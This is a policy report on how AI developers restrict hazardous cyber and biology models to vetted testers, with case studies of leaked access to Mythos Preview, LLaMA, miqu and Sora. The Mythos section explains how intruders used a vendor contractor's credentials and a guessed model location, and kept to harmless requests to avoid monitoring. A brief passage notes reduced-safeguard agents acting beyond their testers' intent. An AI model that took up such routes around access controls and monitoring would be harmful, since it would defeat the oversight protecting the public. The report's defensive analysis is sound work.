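# Contractual and technical controls in trusted-tester programs for hazardous AI models

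## What a trusted-tester program is and what its controls must prevent

In a trusted-tester program, an AI developer gives vetted outsiders access to a model, or to abilities of a model, that the public does not get. Developers run these programs for hazardous models, which are models, or versions of models with reduced safeguards, that could seriously help an attacker. Safeguards are the refusals a developer trains into a model and the automatic filters (classifiers) that block dangerous requests. The two main programs in late 2026 belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both deal with cybersecurity, and each company runs a separate program for biology.

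Developers share such models with outsiders because the models' abilities are dual-use. Finding a flaw in software is the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's maintainer or from someone who has stolen it. A filter strict enough to stop the thief also stops the maintainer, so the developer relaxes the filter for people it has checked.

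That choice shifts the risk to who uses the model and what they do with it. A filter works the same way for every user. A grant is the permission a developer gives to a partner organisation, meaning an outside body admitted to the program. It protects the public only while the people using it are the ones the developer checked and are doing the work they described.

### Neighbouring arrangements

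A commercial beta also limits access to a few customers, but only because the product is unfinished, and the company plans to sell it to everyone later. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its first trusted-tester program, Anthropic stated that it had no plan to make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. An outsider who gets into a trusted-tester program may obtain a tool for attacks, while one who gets into a beta mainly sees the product early.

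In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its own product. Partner organisations in a trusted-tester program mostly use the model to test their own software, so the word "tester" is slightly misleading. Government institutes, however, do test the model itself. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its cyber abilities and safeguards.

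A public release of a model's weights is the opposite of a trusted-tester program. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. The developer therefore cannot vet users or withdraw their access.

### The two main programs

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, saying that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The first group comprised eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the program grew in June by about 150 organisations in over 15 countries,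 each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. A US export directive then temporarily suspended access to both. Meanwhile, a separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, rebuilt that program with three tiers, each with its own permitted work and security requirements: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

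OpenAI started earlier and offered access more widely. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal risk framework. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive variant. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported a plan to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, compared with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name in May and divided access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer refusals for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work, for customers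 who conduct authorised attacks to test systems. By November, OpenAI also had a GPT-6 Cyber model, for which even organisations already in Red needed further approval.

The biology programs are younger or smaller, and less public information is available about them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives researchers Mythos-class models with safeguards suited to professional laboratory work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the program's first participants had been enrolled. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of the company's services for select institutions. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a firm with Anthropic's highest cyber tier is still subject to the ordinary biology filters.

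### What "reduced safeguards" means in practice

Trained refusals and classifiers are separate layers, and a developer can relax one without the other. Training shapes which requests the model itself will carry out. A classifier is a second system that monitors traffic and can intervene without refusing outright. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that for GPT-5.3-Codex the company sent high-risk traffic to a weaker model.

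The difference between the layers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on. It completed 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test consists of the hardest cases, so Blue's low figure tells us little about everyday defensive work. But the results suggest that a stolen Red login would be far more useful to an attacker than a stolen Blue login.

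Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has tight safeguards for the public and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. A partner organisation's access is therefore more like an account setting than a separate product, and anyone who gets into the account can use the model with the looser safeguards.

### How access reaches a tester, and through whose hands

The simplest way to give testers access is through the developer's own service, which can be an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet). The calling program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. A token also identifies the calling program, but an identity system can issue one that expires after a short period.

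Partner organisations can also reach the models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but this sometimes removes a control. Anthropic's program requires by default that human reviewers be able to investigate automated safety alerts. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this, so Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

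None of the access routes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for these programs gives partners a copy of the model weights. A partner with its own copy could use the model without a key, and the developer could not log that use or cut off access.

A narrower route gives customers finished results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who only receives a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic therefore accepts applications for restricted defensive products and for managed services. In a managed service, a partner's staff run the model and review what the customer gets. Anthropic does not yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model. OpenAI bars all customer-facing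 use under ordinary Daybreak access and sends security vendors to a separate partner program.

Six kinds of party can therefore stand between the model and its use:

- The developer, which sets the safeguards, vets applicants and issues grants.
- The cloud provider, where there is one, which serves the model to its own account holders.
- The partner organisation, whose administrators usually decide which users or workspaces (separate areas within an account) receive the grant.
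- The partner's staff, who do the work.
- The partner's contractors. Anthropic tells applicants for Red Team Access who rely on outside testers that the testing firm should apply for itself, and OpenAI forbids sharing Daybreak with third parties.
- The developer's own vendors, such as firms it hires to attack its safeguards before a release. They may reach a model without ever applying to the program.

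The developer typically checks the organisation and leaves its administrators to choose which individuals get access. On Anthropic's larger business plans, access begins only after an administrator assigns it, but on its smaller Team plans, approval immediately gives access to every user in the organisation.

### Five failures

**An outsider uses a tester's access.** Somebody steals a key, borrows a login or finds a way in through a vendor. The April 2026 incident involving Mythos Preview brought this failure to public notice. The intruder has signed no contract, so only a technical control can keep them out. But much of the equipment that needs protecting belongs to the partner, and there the developer usually relies on an attestation, the partner's signed statement that it has a control in place. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes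 both methods. Individuals using the most permissive models had to switch on a hardened login run by OpenAI, whereas organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. Preventing this failure takes both kinds of control, because the developer needs the contract to get the partner to install the technical one.

**A tester exceeds the permitted work.** A vetted professional might probe a competitor's network, or a client's system without the client's consent. Contract terms matter most here because a prompt can't establish whether the tester has permission. In a May demonstration, OpenAI asked two versions of its model to run an exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access offered a safer check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it against a test service. The request, as printed, did not prove who owned the address.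 To address this problem, Anthropic asks in-house red teams (staff who test their employer's systems by attacking them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Monitoring can catch some abuses afterwards, and classifiers can still block work that no access tier allows.

The model can also behave in ways the tester did not intend. OpenAI lists this kind of misalignment alongside misuse as a risk of running with reduced safeguards. It advises customers to keep agents with reduced safeguards in isolated environments, away from production systems and the open internet. Stopping a runaway agent requires a technical barrier, since a contract can only settle who is responsible for the agent's actions.

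An exploit is text or code that can spread, and once it is in a partner's files, the developer's filters no longer reach it. A duty of confidentiality still binds at least the people who agreed to it, but the developer's technical controls have to work earlier, by limiting what the model outputs. Even sharing only finished results carries risk, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker until they are repaired. Anthropic evidently recognized this in April, when it published only a cryptographic hash for many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic considered checking, disclosing and repairing them the new bottleneck.

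**Somebody copies the weights.** A partner's contract does almost nothing to prevent this, because the partner never holds the weights. They sit on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and only the technical security of those servers can protect them. The developer can write security duties into its agreement with the cloud company, but that agreement doesn't bind a thief. Anyone with a copy can run the model without classifiers or logs and retrain it to remove its remaining refusals. Because the public and restricted versions of Anthropic's model share the same underlying model, Anthropic must also protect the weights behind its public service to keep the hazardous version secure.

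**A rival trains on the outputs.** Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counts it as a safety risk, not just a commercial problem, because the copied abilities can then reach the public without adequate safeguards. A trusted tester's outputs would be especially valuable for distillation because they include material that the public version withholds. A contract can forbid the practice, but while that has some force against a partner with a verified name and business registration, it has little against the thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic says distillers often use. For those, the company relies on technical obstacles. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, which is a known way to extract that reasoning. Neither control is enough alone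 inside a trusted-tester program, because a partner scanning millions of lines of its own code has a legitimate reason to collect outputs in bulk.

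## How testers' access has leaked: four cases

At least four times since 2023, unapproved people have gained access to a restricted AI model, apparently through someone to whom the developer had given access. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the only one of the four models withheld because of its hacking ability. The other three were Meta's LLaMA, a Mistral model that users call "miqu", and OpenAI's video generator Sora. They were less dangerous, but their developers also gave them to selected outsiders before, or instead of, the public, so the leaks are still useful evidence about which controls work.

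### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Outsiders were using Mythos before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. In late March, Fortune (2026) reviewed a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, and the company then confirmed that "early access customers" were trying the model. The lapse revealed that Mythos existed and that Anthropic considered it a serious cybersecurity risk, but it did not expose the model itself. The Glasswing partners also had access from 7 April, but the people who got in without authorization do not seem to have come through any of them. Anthropic also works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, and the reported access ran through the systems of one of those vendors.

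Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April. According to one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, a handful of people in a private online forum had reached the model on launch day and had used it regularly since. The source also showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). This is good evidence that the group had Mythos on the day of the demonstration, but much weaker evidence of when the access began, and no evidence of how they got it.

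SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The group used the credentials of a forum member who reportedly works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. To find the model, they also used information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group made an educated guess at the model's online location, based on how Anthropic had named earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group learned those naming habits from the Mercor data, which would reconcile the two accounts. The same article reports that Mercor's attackers got in through a compromised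 open-source tool called LiteLLM.

Nobody has said publicly whether the contractor's job already covered Mythos, so it is unclear which controls failed. If it did, the failure was a shared login. If it did not, the permission check also failed, because an account without permission to open a model should be blocked even when its user knows the model's location. The guesswork about the location suggests that the vendor's environment did let a valid login reach a model nobody had assigned to it.

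The press accounts also differ on some details. Tom's Hardware calls the other users the contractor's colleagues, whereas SiliconANGLE and The Next Web describe a forum group. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds a detail that SiliconANGLE and The Next Web don't mention, which is that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors who do penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). If true, this would matter because a shared account's log can't show who was using it. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the API that serves Anthropic's customers.

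#### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. The company said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. That statement came within about a day of the story and did not rule out further activity.

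*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, comes closest to reporting an outcome. The agency wrote that Anthropic reported having revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns. If the agency relayed this correctly, Anthropic had by then accepted that the unauthorised access was real, which it had not done in its first statement. The bulletin also puts the number of intruders at three, a figure it takes from press and other open reporting. It dates the launch of the preview to 14 April, a week after the actual date, so its details deserve some caution.

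Several parts of the story therefore still rest on Bloomberg's source: the launch-day start of the group's access, the contractor's role, the help from the Mercor data, and the claim that the group used Mythos only for harmless things. The more worrying claim that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models also rests on that source. Hackread noted that no confirmed evidence supported it, and that Anthropic had neither named the vendor nor described the full extent of the exposure. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation since.

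#### How long it lasted and who noticed

If the source is right about when the access began, it lasted between 14 and 21 days. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, on day 14. The access had ended by 28 April, day 21, but neither Anthropic nor the California agency has said when it was revoked.

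The public evidence suggests that a journalist noticed the intrusion before the developer did. Anthropic has not said that it had spotted the activity before Bloomberg asked about it, and its first statement refers only to a report. Anthropic may have known more than it said, but if it had caught the intruders itself, it would have had good reason to say so.

The group's behaviour helps explain why it went unnoticed. Its members reportedly used the model for simple jobs such as making websites and avoided security work so that Anthropic would not notice them. The Next Web reports that they described their motive as curiosity, which is consistent with taking care to keep their access. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests would not normally flag a request for a website. To catch this group, Anthropic or its vendor would have had to check who was logging in and from where, or question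 why an evaluation contractor was building websites on a model meant for finding security flaws.

A group that used Mythos for attacks would have given the same monitoring more to detect. But Glasswing partners use the model to look for exploitable flaws all day, so an attacker's requests might have looked like ordinary work, especially if the attacker was patient. Daring Fireball argues that if forum hobbyists had access, there is little reason to assume that Chinese or Russian intelligence did not. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached the model, but he offered no evidence. The reported route depended on a willing contractor, so a foreign service would have to recruit or deceive such a person, or steal their login. That is a real obstacle, but Anthropic didn't create it, and nobody seems to have shown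 that Anthropic could have detected a quiet intruder without help.

Lindner also argued that a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That may be true, but this leak apparently came through a vendor, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, came closer to identifying the problem when he told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack". But he went too far in concluding that access controls are a policy and not an architecture, because a system can refuse logins from unknown devices or requests for unassigned models. The reporting suggests that the vendor's system did neither. Developers can set their vendors' duties by contract.

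Once Anthropic knew, it cut off the group's access. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the group had copied the weights, so it could no longer use the model and kept only what it had already produced.

### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta had no such remedy when LLaMA leaked. The company announced this family of four language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Meta reviewed applications case by case, and approved applicants downloaded the weights under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research.

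About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download a file from one another, so there is no central server that a company could ask to remove it. Meta did not publicly identify the person responsible. A spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, which leaves open whether an approved researcher broke the licence or someone got approval under false pretences. In either case, once a recipient had downloaded the weights, only the licence restricted sharing them.

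The person who posted the link wanted people to use it, so nobody had to detect this leak. One user proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, saying it would save Meta bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or download tools. This may have made the weights slightly harder to find, but the torrent kept working.

Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had retrained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. The Stanford team worked within Meta's research terms and did not rely on the leak, but its project shows how cheaply anyone with the weights could change the model's behaviour. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. A month later Meta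 released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most businesses to use. Meta evidently did not consider the leak a disaster, and it may have been right, since LLaMA's abilities were modest. A developer that lost the weights of a hazardous model would be in the same position with much more at stake.

### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in a similar way ten months later, through a business customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users found that it performed well and resembled Mistral's models, and began to speculate about its origin.

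Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question on X on 31 January, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that the model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning compressed by storing its numbers less precisely.

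A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model or text. Mensch did not explain how this one worked. A mark shared by all copies would only have let Mistral confirm that the model was its own, whereas a different mark for each customer would have let it trace the leak to one organisation. Mensch's confident account of the culprit, within days of the upload, is consistent with individual marks, but equally consistent with a confession. Either kind of watermark helps only after a leak, once someone has found a copy to examine.

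The model leaked because the customer failed to control its own employee, and because Mistral had let the customer have a copy at all. Mensch described the distribution as quite open, so the arrangement was looser than a modern trusted-tester program. The upload was public within days, but nobody outside the companies knows how long the employee had been sharing the model before that. Mistral could have asked Hugging Face to delete the files, but Mensch instead left a good-humoured comment suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. This was also realistic, since deleting the files would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

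### OpenAI's Sora, November 2024

OpenAI kept Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, on its own servers. In February 2024 it began giving access to people who tested it for potential harms and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. According to the artists, their group grew to about 300.

On 26 November, some of the testers put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora. The page apparently passed the public's requests to OpenAI using the testers' access. In an open letter, the group accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and objected to needing the company's approval before sharing any video. They wrote that they were not against AI as a tool for art. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

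The page worked for about three hours, by the group's account, before OpenAI stopped it by suspending Sora for all the early-access artists, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. OpenAI did not say why it suspended everyone. Perhaps it could not tell quickly which accounts the page was using, or perhaps it feared that others would join in. Suspending every tester would do far more harm in a program whose testers are repairing software for banks and hospitals.

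In this case, the program's terms did not stop people who had decided to break them in public, and the credentials worked even when strangers were supplying the prompts. Better credentials would have helped only in part. Binding a key to one device, for example, can stop a stranger who has copied it, but a tester can still relay other people's requests through the approved device.

### What the four leaks have in common

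| | Mythos Preview (2026) | LLaMA (2023) | miqu (2024) | Sora (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders received | Hosted access for partners and vendors | Weights for approved researchers | A model for early-access customers | Hosted access for artists and safety testers |
| Control that failed | A contractor's login, and probably the limits on what it could open (reported) | Research licence | Customer's control over an employee | Program terms, and credentials that strangers could use indirectly |
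| Who brought it to light | A source who went to Bloomberg | The person who posted it | The uploader, then users who guessed the origin | The artists themselves |
| Length of access | 14 to 21 days, if the source is right about the start | No end | No end | About three hours |
| Developer's remaining options | Revoke access | Takedown requests | Identify the model, ask for credit | Suspend all early-access artists |

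Nobody appears to have broken into the developer's own systems in any of the four cases. In three of them, someone with legitimate access passed it on, and the same probably happened with LLaMA. The reported motives were curiosity for the Mythos group, enthusiasm for the Mistral customer's employee and protest for the artists. The motive behind the LLaMA leak is unknown. Vetting can do only so much to prevent such leaks, because everyone whose motive is known would probably have passed a check for criminal records or hostile connections. The threat of a lawsuit might have made the employee hesitate, but it evidently did not deter the artists, who broke the rules publicly.

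Once the leaks were discovered, OpenAI and Anthropic could end the access because every request still went through a system that they or a vendor controlled, whereas Meta and Mistral could not recall the leaked copies. This is a strong argument for hosted access to hazardous models, although it helps only once the developer knows about the leak. Sora was open to anyone for three hours. The Mythos group, by its source's account, had access for more than a hundred times as long, mainly because, unlike the artists who opened Sora, it did not announce what it was doing.

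None of the four is a clear example of a developer's own monitoring catching a leak first. But four publicised leaks are too poor a sample to show that such monitoring never works. A developer that catches a shared login within an hour has little reason to publicise it, so the successes are largely missing. Leaks that nobody noticed, or that a company found and kept quiet, are also missing, and those matter most for a hazardous model. The Mythos leak would probably have stayed out of public view for longer if the source had not gone to Bloomberg. An intruder who wanted the model for espionage or crime would have had no reason to contact a reporter.

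## Who is admitted: vetting, tiers and the number of partners

Somebody has to check three things before a request reaches a hazardous model: whether the organisation is eligible, whether the user is the person the developer or the partner approved, and whether the request is allowed. People often treat these as a single check called "vetting", but the forum group that reportedly used Mythos Preview would have failed only the second. The contractor's employer was presumably eligible, and a request to build a website is harmless, but the group's members weren't the people Anthropic or its vendor had approved.

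Eligibility still matters because it determines who is granted access, how far safeguards are relaxed for them, and how many people could leak their access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Since October, a lone bug bounty hunter with a paid account has been able to apply for its successors, because all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program now include Mythos models. What separates the tiers is how far Anthropic lowers the cyber safeguards. Anthropic sets these terms:

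| Tier | Intended for | Who may apply | User cap | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testers of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 | None |

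Defense Access applicants mostly provide evidence of identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to some basic login security. Both describe their security work. These checks establish that the applicant exists and has put its name to a description, but not that the description is true, and two days leave little time to verify it.

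Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence, which depends on the applicant:

- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), authority to assign entries in the CVE list (the public catalogue of software flaws), or recent credit for a flaw in that list.
- A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a recent redacted report, work order or client reference.
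- An in-house red team shows that its employer has a real security program, for example through an independent audit or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also names its lead, gives its headcount, and offers some proof of skill.
- A government red team supplies the same information about the team but doesn't have to document a wider security program.

Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check itself, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The rule is sensible, but checkable evidence varies in strength. Accreditation means that an accreditation body has examined the firm's work, while a CVE credit proves only that the firm found a flaw, which a company that sells exploits to criminals could also do. AI models are also making CVE credits easier to earn.

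An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems and list the work that it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself. This test of need, which the lower tiers mostly lack, is a good one because admitting a trustworthy organisation with no use for the extra abilities only adds another place for them to leak. Project Glasswing members, however, enter this tier without fresh approval for current models. Anthropic chose many of them for how much they need protecting. In June, it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some of those partners may have little need to run high-risk attacks themselves.

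An applicant that asks for too much access gets any lower tier it qualifies for while the review continues, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Reapplying helps honest organisations that sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest ones repeated chances to learn what evidence works.

### How the user caps work

On Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the cap, even those who never use the model. This makes sense if administrators can add anyone, including themselves, to an approved workspace. If the organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose program access until it is back within the limit.

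Suppose a company with Specialized Access has 22 testers and three administrators, which puts it exactly at its limit of 25. If it appoints a fourth administrator, even for an unrelated reason, all 22 testers lose access. This penalty is harsh and could interrupt an important test, but it gives the company a strong reason to keep few administrators. Unlike most eligibility rules, this one does not rely on the partner to report on itself, because the console enforces it.

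A partner may add people without a new application if they belong to the team it named and meet the tier's security requirements. Counting users through the console is easier than checking whether they should have access, so a partner could stay within its cap and still give a seat to the wrong person.

### Grounds for refusal and the US government's role

In October, Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access. Its main business might fall outside defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it is and what it does. The list also included the organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access. Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The list was gone from the program page by early December, but Anthropic still reserves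 the right to narrow or withdraw access.

Diversion means that an approved recipient passes a capability to someone the supplier would have refused. Compelled access, by contrast, is a risk even with an entirely honest applicant if a government can legally order the company to open its account or hand over its findings. A strong login doesn't prevent this, because an approved employee would be the one logging in. The only reliable remedy at the admission stage is to refuse the company or give it less access.

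The caution about military and intelligence customers is in slight tension with the rule that government red teams may apply for Red Team Access. The likely distinction is between a government team testing its own systems and a contractor whose business is to pass capabilities on. Anthropic cites the risk of such transfer as its reason for caution.

The US government also helps to decide who enters the top tier. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but its published rules do not specify which agency takes part or whether it has a veto. In June, after its export directive had suspended access to Mythos 5, the government let Anthropic restore the model to a selected group of more than 100 companies and institutions (Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). On the same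 day, OpenAI gave a new model of its own a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

Government review can draw on intelligence about an applicant that no company could gather by itself. But an applicant may then be rejected for reasons that Anthropic doesn't control and perhaps can't explain.

### OpenAI's two tiers and a further gate

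OpenAI's Daybreak program has a similar structure. Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red is open only to approved organisations and a few individuals admitted as exceptions. Any employee may start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access.

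OpenAI says the factors it weighs include identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, but it gives no checklist like Anthropic's. The last factor favours applicants with wide reach, such as a vendor whose product protects thousands of customers. Valuing reach is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's complaint in April about others "picking winners and losers".

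The tiers also differ in which models they lower safeguards on. Blue reduces refusals on several older general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public, and only Red lowers them. Anthropic instead offers the newest Mythos to every tier and varies the safeguards.

Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and a security setup that OpenAI verifies. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a small number of approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber first. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, the model also has extra identity and account requirements and more frequent checks on high-risk requests.

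OpenAI also admits only a small group of partners. In June, the security newsletter CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations. The companies differed mainly in what they offered everyone else.

### The argument for a small circle

In August, Anthropic described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. For that to justify keeping the circle small, four things have to be true:

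1. Attackers do not have an equally good model.
2. Access stays with the people the developer vetted.
3. Those people use their lead to fix flaws.
4. The lead lasts long enough for the fixes to reach users.

If attackers already have an equal model, for instance, the restriction mostly handicaps the defenders outside the circle.

#### How far behind attackers are

Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest to measure. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through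 most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

Uren (2026) took a stronger view in June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such abilities could no longer be confined to benign users. That claim was premature for the models then available. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release.

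By August, Uren's case was stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was close to the 85.6% that CyberMaterial had reported two months earlier for OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, though the test conditions may have differed. But GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests a skill more important to attackers, turning flaws into working attacks.

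Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October, Epoch AI was counting it among models anyone can download, so the partners' head start was short.

If the six-to-seven-month lag holds for Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent was due between early October and early November. This date is projected from a general trend, and a particular model can arrive earlier or later. Newer Mythos versions would still have a lead. The premise therefore holds for the latest restricted model but probably stops holding for each model within a year. It may never have held for a state with a strong unreleased model of its own, which a comparison of public models would miss.

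#### How the number of partners affects leaks

The Mythos Preview incident is direct evidence against the premise that access stays with the vetted, and the risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. An illustrative calculation shows how quickly. Assume that each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given year, and that each partner's chance is independent of the others'. With *n* partners, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

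1 − 0.995^*n*

If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Those are roughly the sizes of Glasswing before and after its June expansion, but the 0.5% is invented, and nobody has enough data to estimate the true rate. To admit 200 partners at the same overall risk as 50, a developer would have to cut each partner's chance of a leak to about 0.125%, a quarter of the original rate. Better vetting and controls can in principle offset the risk of adding partners.

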